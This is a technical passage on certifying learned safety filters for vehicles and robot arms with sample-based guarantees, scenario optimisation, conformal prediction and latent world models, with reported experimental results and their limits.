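The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a thirteen-variable quadrotor needs no more samples than a car. Tolerating failures takes more samples for the same claim:

| Failures seen | Samples needed for $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ | Failure rate among the samples |
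|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,809 | 0 |
| 1 | about 16,700 | 0.006% |
| 10 | about 34,400 | 0.029% |
| 100 | about 156,000 | 0.064% |

The 2022 paper used an older, looser formula, $N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\big)$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, it requires 75,683 samples, while the exact expression requires 36,823. Both formulas come from scenario optimisation, which replaces the infinitely many constraints of an optimisation problem with $N$ randomly chosen ones. Here each state supplies one constraint, and tolerating $k$ failures means discarding $k$ constraints.

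Lin and Bansal (2023) give the version that allows failures in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. They derive the formula a second time with conformal prediction, a method that machine-learning researchers use to attach error rates to any model's output. Each state gets the score $-J(x)$, so failures score zero or more. If $N$ sampled states and one new state come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it scores higher than the sample ranked $k+1$ from the top is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. If only $k$ samples failed, the sample at that rank is safe, so the new state is safe with probability at least $(N-k)/(N+1)$.

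That probability is an average over all sample draws. The safe fraction for a single draw follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$, whose tail gives the same binomial sum. The ranking argument requires $k$ to be fixed in advance, but an engineer counts the failures after sampling. The binomial argument doesn't have this requirement, so the final formula still holds.

Lin and Bansal believed they were the first to prove a strong link between the two methods. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) later worked out the link in both directions in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. A follow-up, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends the link to general methods that discard samples.

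The formula applies to one fixed set, but the procedure tests several thresholds and keeps one that passes. Each round uses new samples and has a chance of at most $\beta$ of passing a bad set, so the chance over four rounds is at most $4\beta$. At $\beta = 10^{-16}$ this is negligible, and even a thousand thresholds chosen in advance would raise the bound only to $10^{-13}$. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray object that Lin and Bansal's guarantee covers only a single threshold and is often conservative as a result. They test a family of thresholds with a guarantee that holds for all of them at once, and keep the largest set that meets the required rate.

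### Results for the rocket and the three cars

In the 2022 tests, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, Lin and Bansal checked each corrected set on a million new samples. The set from the undertrained car network had 3 failures. For a fully trained network, the threshold was −0.0016, so the learned tube was slightly too cautious and the correction made it smaller. That corrected set had 32 failures. The set for three cooperating cars, a system with nine state variables, had 5 failures, but the correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe set. These failure rates are 30 to 300 times lower than the guaranteed limit of 0.1 percent, partly because the guarantee has to allow for an unlucky draw of samples.

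The rocket also had 5 failures in a million. Its two control inputs range from −250 to 250, and the task is to enter a box that extends 20 metres to either side of the pad and 20 metres above it. The task sets no limit on speed or tilt in the box, so a rocket that falls into it at high speed counts as having landed.

The 2022 procedure is fragile because one failing sample with a high learned value can remove a large part of the safe set. For the three cars, the largest set without a failure filled 0.56 of the state space. Lin and Bansal had drawn 3,684,118 samples, exactly the number needed to certify a set without failures at $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$. When they accepted a guarantee of 99.974 percent instead of 99.999 percent, the certified set grew to 0.81 of the state space. The binomial formula gives a guarantee of about 99.974 percent for 731 failures in that many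 samples. Allowing a 10 percent chance of error instead of $10^{-16}$ raises the guarantee to 99.979 percent for the same number of failures.

Lin and Bansal then used the simulations to improve the set itself. They retrained the value network to predict $J$, the result the original control achieves, and weighted errors on the cautious side a thousandth as much as errors on the dangerous side. The table gives the share of the state space they could certify at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$.

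| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The no-go zones are a wall 100 metres high and 10 metres wide to the left of the pad, and the airspace below it. The original network's set for this task had so many failures that no threshold met the requirement. In the simpler rocket problem, most of the gain came from states whose trajectories leave the region the network was trained on. The learned values there were wrong, but the control they produced still worked. The safe-set percentages quoted earlier for the later versions of DeepReach are also based on scores of this kind.

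### Where failures can remain

A failure rate of 0.1 percent is a fraction of the volume of the state space, and in many dimensions a region can be wide in every variable yet have very little volume. A block that spans half the range of each of the quadrotor's thirteen variables fills only 0.012 percent of the space. If every state in that block failed, a test with 13,809 samples would still have almost a one-in-five chance of drawing none of them. In nine variables, a block that spans a tenth of each range fills a billionth of the space, so even millions of samples would almost certainly miss it.

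Volume also depends on how the engineer draws the samples. Lin and Bansal draw them uniformly from the learned safe set, but the states of real vehicles aren't spread evenly over the state space. If a vehicle's starting states are nowhere more than ten times as concentrated as the samples, its failure rate is at most ten times $\varepsilon$. No such bound applies to a vehicle that always starts from the same few states.

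A safety filter makes this worse because it switches to the learned control exactly at the edge of the set. That edge has no volume, so every state on it could fail without affecting the guarantee. With the faulty car network, the correct threshold is 18, but a threshold of 14.65 leaves only 0.1 percent of the accepted states unsafe. The unsafe states are all at high speed and next to the edge. Whenever a driver approaches at 30 m/s without braking, the filter takes over 86.7 metres from the wall and the car still hits the wall at almost 6 m/s, even though the set satisfies the 0.1 percent guarantee.

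A later paper, *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026), certifies a coarse set for the whole region before flight, then refines it in flight by sampling more in the area that matters to the vehicle. When the vehicle is outside the coarse set, the program finds the nearest point on that set's boundary and simulates the learned control from random states in a ball around that point. If any fail, the program shrinks the ball to exclude them and samples again. If the vehicle is in neither certified set, a model-based controller steers it towards one. The method raised the success rate in simulated races with a drone modelled by twelve state variables.

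Smith and colleagues count only the last round of samples as verification and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. The earlier argument about repeated rounds suggests that each round can raise the chance of error by as much as $\beta$. This matters more here because their example $\beta$ is 0.001 instead of $10^{-16}$.

The handover can also be calibrated on data. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, uses conformal prediction to set the point at which the learned safe policy takes over, and derives guarantees for the combined controller. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold during operation by comparing the learned value at each state with the value one step later. This removes the assumption that the data come from one fixed distribution,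 but the guarantee limits only the average rate over time of actions that are unsafe under the learned value function. A long safe stretch can make up for a cluster of bad actions, and an action that the network wrongly rates as safe doesn't count toward this rate.

### What one simulated flight proves

Without a disturbance, a safe simulation proves that its starting state is safe, because the simulated control keeps the system safe from that state. The proof holds only for that state, the simulated horizon and the model, and it assumes that the simulator's time steps are small enough not to miss a collision. A failed simulation doesn't prove that its starting state is unsafe, but Lin and Bansal's procedure cautiously removes the state anyway.

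With a disturbance, a safe simulation shows only that the control survives the simulated disturbance. A failed simulation is more informative, because it proves that the learned control can't guarantee safety from that state. Suppose a network has learned the braking car's edge as $v^2/10$, which is correct without a disturbance, but the real car faces pushes of up to 1 m/s², so the true edge is $v^2/8$. For speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 200 metres, 4.4 percent of the states the network accepts are unsafe. Simulations without a push would never find a failure, so with enough of them the formula would support an arbitrarily low violation rate.

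Simulating random disturbances helps only if the real ones have the same distribution, and a learned disturbance may not be the worst one. Lin and Bansal's experiments have no disturbance, and both papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Wang and colleagues note that such methods generally limit how often violations happen but need not account for the worst case.

An engineer who knows how the disturbance is distributed can accept a probability for each state. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) guarantees that, for all but a fraction $\alpha_1$ of the states, the next state is safe with probability at least $1 - \alpha_2$. The sample size grows with $1/(\alpha_1\alpha_2)$, so setting both to 0.1 percent takes tens of millions of samples. The guarantee covers only a single step. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic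 Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) learns such probabilities for whole tasks and allows unbounded disturbances. When the disturbances are random, its sets are less conservative and more accurate than worst-case sets. The probabilities no longer apply against an opponent that adapts to the vehicle.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray simulate the robot without disturbances, but their check covers every disturbance within a given bound. They assume a known limit $r(t)$ on how far any permitted disturbance can push the robot from its simulated path by time $t$ if it repeats the same controls. A simulation succeeds only if the path stays more than $r(t)$ from every obstacle and ends at least $r(t)$ inside the goal. The guarantee over states is still statistical, but for each state that passes, the result holds against all permitted disturbances. Because the robot doesn't correct its course in this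 calculation, $r(t)$ never shrinks. For a car pushed at up to 1 m/s², it is $t^2/2$, which is 8 metres after four seconds and 50 after ten. Like the earlier check with balls of possible states, the method therefore suits short manoeuvres that end at a goal.

The third response is to drop sampling and solve the equation for the controller in use. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, fix the controller $\pi$, so that only the opponent has a choice left, and the Hamiltonian becomes

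$$H = \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x, \pi(x), d)$$

If a program can't find this minimum exactly, it can compute upper and lower bounds on the controller's output and let the opponent choose any output between them. This can only lower the value, so the result is conservative. Apart from numerical error, no permitted disturbance can make this controller fail from any state in the resulting set, including states on its edge. When a state fails, the solution also gives the disturbance that causes the failure. But solving the equation on a grid brings back the curse of dimensionality, which sampling avoids.

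## A robot that judges safety through cameras and a learned model

Every safe set so far has required an equation for the dynamics, a function $l$ written by an engineer, and a state known exactly except between samples. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has none of these. Nobody has a practical equation for a soft bag full of loose pieces, "some sweets are on the table" isn't a distance, and the arm's cameras can't show how the sweets lie inside the bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained neural networks to replace all three and computed the unsafe states from them.

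The calculation has to work backwards because a spill becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible. Once the arm has jerked the closed end of the bag upwards, the sweets fall out even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag.

### From images to a value function

A world model is a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change if the robot takes a given action. Its encoder compresses the current camera images and the prediction from the previous step into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. Its transition model predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and an action $a$. Training needs only recordings of images and actions, so nobody has to decide what the entries of $z$ mean.

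The latent state replaces $x$, and the transition model replaces $f$. The failure function is a classifier $\ell(z)$. A person marks the recorded images that show a failure, and training pushes $\ell$ above a small positive constant for safe images and below the negative of that constant for failures. The value function then solves the discounted safety Bellman equation given earlier, with discount factor $\gamma$. For each action, the equation averages the value over the possible next states predicted by the transition model. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate solution entirely inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets during training. The program encodes a random recorded image, simulates a short run from there, then repeats from another image. In one test the runs lasted only 25 steps, because longer ones drift too far from the recordings.

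An average is a weaker safeguard than the worst case, which the equations with a disturbance used. If a lift leads to a value of 1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8 and the lift counts as safe. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several sampled predictions instead.

A classifier also makes discounting more dangerous, because its output may not fall gradually as a failure approaches. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 for every safe image and −1 for every spill. If a spill is unavoidable and $k$ steps away, the value is $1 - 2\gamma^k$, which is positive once $\gamma^k$ drops below one half. At 15 decisions per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, an unavoidable spill looks safe if it is more than about 4.6 seconds away. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, that threshold is nearly 8 minutes.

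### Tests against a known tube

A grid program can compute the true tube for a car that steers around a disc at constant speed. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on 2,000 random drives, using 128-by-128-pixel images and the car's heading. They compared the result with a value function that the same method learned from the true state and dynamics.

| Measure | From images | From the true state |
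|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states marked safe, share of all states | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states marked unsafe, share of all states | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Safe starts from which the learned control avoided the disc | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The image-based version made fewer dangerous errors and more cautious ones, so using the world model reduced accuracy only slightly here. A filter built on a second world model, trained only on drives that went straight or turned left, marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This error was cautious because the recordings lacked a way to escape. If recordings lack a danger instead, the filter marks unsafe states as safe.

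In a simulated task closer to the bag, an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones, which it may touch and tilt but must not topple. In one recording of 28 steps, the classifier detects the failure only at the last step, when the blocks have fallen, but the value function marks the state as unsafe at step 14, when they begin to tip. Over 50 runs, a block toppled in 36 percent without the filter and 20 percent with it, and the share of clean lifts was 64 percent without it and 80 percent with it. With another filter, which estimated the risk of failure, a block toppled in 28 percent of runs. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22 percent but left the task unfinished in 70 percent.

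### Trials with a real bag

For the hardware trials, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of a robot arm with two cameras and an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag cleanly in 150 and spilled Skittles in 150. The encoder divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, so the latent state has 98,304 numbers.

A person then operated the arm with the filter active. The filter stopped a sharp lift by the bag's closed end, slowed a side-to-side swing and did not intervene in a lift by the open end. The same filter also supervised two controllers trained by imitation. One had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With an unsealed bag, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved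 a single sweet and the other lost 24 percent of the sweets, whereas the unfiltered controller often lost about 85 percent. The other controller had learned a good grip, and it lost one sweet in total both with and without the filter.

Four spills in 15 runs are consistent with a true spill rate anywhere from about 8 to 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The improvement is probably real, but with an exact value function and a known state the filter would have prevented every spill, because the bag starts flat on the table and the arm can leave it there.

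### Safe according to the model

Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In practice they claim no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong, and nobody knows how an error in one affects the others.

Nakamura and colleagues replayed a known unsafe lift with bags absent from the training data. The filter still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, though with one of them it began to override the lift before the spill. M&M's bags are stiffer than Skittles bags, and some of the sweets weigh more. The researchers suspect that the encoder handled the new appearance well, but that the transition model, trained on one kind of bag, predicted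 the wrong motion.

A better solver can't fix this. Like the braking car on an unexpectedly steep road, the robot can have a safe set that is exact for its model and still fail because the model is wrong. Forward propagation with the same model would also be wrong.

Every safe set depends on its model in this way, but an engineer with a written equation can measure how far the real system departs from it. A bounded disturbance or the margin in *ConDR*'s loss can then cover the difference. A latent state has no physical units and no true equation to compare with, so a bound on the model's error is hard to prove.

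### Counting the unfamiliar as failure

A world model's prediction can look normal even when it is wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on pictures of a car, without recordings of the car entering a forbidden region. When they simulated a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the picture. A value function learned from such predictions rates the drive as safe.

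Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train between 5 and 10 extra networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent state, each giving a mean and a spread. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The measure of disagreement is

$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k)$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, $u$ is zero. Random motion alone therefore doesn't count as unfamiliar. The failure function becomes

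$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\,\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\,\}$$

with a positive constant $\kappa$, so the backward calculation avoids both visible failures and transitions whose disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$.

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on recordings held out from training. In their hardware test, which used 30 such recordings, this guarantees with probability at least 90 percent that a new recording of the same kind has at least 90 percent of its steps below the threshold. The guarantee limits false alarms, but not how often an unfamiliar transition has a low $u$ and is treated as familiar, because they had no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on.

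The filter's errors depend heavily on the threshold $\epsilon$. In a car test whose recordings contained no failures, the calibrated filter marked 5 percent of unsafe states as safe. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 increased this share to 56 percent. Lowering $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced it to 3 percent, but the share of safe states marked unsafe rose from 7 to 15 percent.

Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe helps most when recordings of dangerous ones are scarce. With 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, the earlier filter marked 30 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 percent for the new one. With 500 random drives, the two filters were equally accurate.

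### The cost in usefulness

If the recordings of the braking car only cover speeds up to 15 m/s and the program counts every faster state as a failure, the filter would never let the car reach 20 m/s, even half a kilometre from the wall, where that speed is safe.

Seo and colleagues measured this drawback using a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table shows results from 1,000 random starts for each filter.

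| Filter | Clean success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of time the filter acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and disagreement $u$ | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Known failures and total spread of the predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Adding $u$ cut failures by a third, but the filter acted about five times as often and left eight times as many tasks unfinished. The measure separates disagreement from random motion because, without that separation (last row), the arm completed fewer tasks than with no filter at all, although the failure rate was slightly lower.

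Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences on a real arm playing Jenga, each of which had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82 percent of replays with the earlier filter and 8 percent with the new one. The new filter intervened 19 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the earlier one. The replays measure how well a filter prevents falls but not whether the arm can still do its task, since a filter that froze the arm would have had no failures. In separate trials, a human operator could still tilt and pull blocks freely, but the paper gives no success rate for those trials.

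The car tests also understate the drawback of penalizing unfamiliar states. States beyond the edge of the image are unfamiliar but safe, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to exempt them from the penalty, which a robot with only cameras couldn't do.

If even the safe action leads to too much disagreement, the filter detects that it is no longer reliable, and the robot halts and waits for help, as it did when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting works for a robot arm at a table but not for a vehicle in flight. Seo and colleagues add that the method assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state, and that the model can still mispredict a familiar transition.

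### Known dynamics, uncertain state

Many vehicles fall between these extremes. Their equations of motion are accurate, but they know their state only through noisy sensors. Adding the sensor error to the disturbance doesn't solve this, because the standard equation lets the control respond to the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know.

The fixed-controller method of Lin and colleagues, described earlier, avoids the problem. The controller now acts on an estimate of the state, and the opponent chooses the disturbance and a perception error within known bounds.

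Lin and colleagues tested this on an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and set bounds wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. In the calculation, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the bounds cover no more than 99.68 percent of the observed errors. Wider bounds include errors that would drive it off.

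About one error in 300 lies outside that bound. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one such error, although a single large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway. The calculation also helps in choosing the steering gains, because at 99.7 percent coverage the original gains fail but some others pass.

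The second case is a lunar rover whose position error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis while its headlights are off. Turning them on resets the error but uses a lot of energy. The backward calculation gives the longest time the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. Simulating 10,000 runs from every grid state with random errors missed many unsafe states that the calculation found.

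Lin and colleagues also compared their method with set propagation. For a simpler version of the rover with a neural controller, they applied the forward tools of the verification program NNV 2.0 to the reversed dynamics and enclosed the result in a box at every step. The resulting tube was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a 0.5-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. The rover has only three state variables, which suits a grid, and a tighter shape than a box would have narrowed the gap.

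### Making uncertainty part of the state

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* keeps the control free to choose, but lets it depend only on what the vehicle knows. The state consists of the estimate $\hat x$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, the matrix that describes how large the estimation error is likely to be in each direction. The failure function becomes

$$l(\hat x, \Sigma) = l(\hat x) - \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)}$$

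where $\Sigma$ covers the position variables and the square root is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. The opponent controls how far each measurement differs from its predicted value, up to $\kappa$ standard deviations. It can therefore shift the estimate in the worst way at every moment.

The braking car shows why the covariance has to be part of the state. Suppose the car enters a tunnel at 20 m/s, and the standard deviation of its estimated distance to the wall grows from 1 to 2 metres during the 5 seconds it needs to stop. A filter that adds a margin of three current standard deviations brakes at an estimated 53 metres. Under the worst disturbance, the car stops at an estimated 3 metres, or 1.5 standard deviations, from the wall, so there is a 7 percent chance that it has hit the wall. A filter that accounts for the growing uncertainty brakes at an estimated 56 metres.

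The simulations compare *Estimation-Aware Reachability* with an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter that treats the estimate as exact, and with the same filter plus a fixed margin for the largest expected uncertainty. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, with $\kappa = 3$.

| System | Ordinary filter | Fixed margin | Estimation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, worst-case pursuer, medium initial uncertainty | 26.9% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
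| Quadrotor flying past a disc in wind | 70.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Car locating itself by a distant beacon | 61.3% | 0 | 0 |

The vehicles also avoided collisions with the fixed margin in two of the three cases, but it made them more cautious. The car's filter acted in 49 percent of time steps with the fixed margin and in 29 percent with the estimation-aware tube. In the aircraft game, the estimation-aware filter intervened more often, in 99 percent of runs compared with 64 percent for the fixed margin.

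With two uncertain position variables and $\kappa = 3$, a state outside the tube is free of collision at that moment with probability at least 98.9 percent, provided the estimation errors follow a normal distribution and $\Sigma$ is accurate. For ten chosen moments together, the guaranteed probability drops to 89 percent. The proof also assumes an exact value function, but the learned tube for the two aircraft left out between 4 and 9 percent of the tube that a grid program computed.

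Including the covariance of $n$ estimated variables adds $n(n+1)/2$ variables to the state. The steering car therefore has nine state variables instead of three, which a neural solver can still handle. A quadrotor that had to estimate all thirteen of its state variables would have 104.
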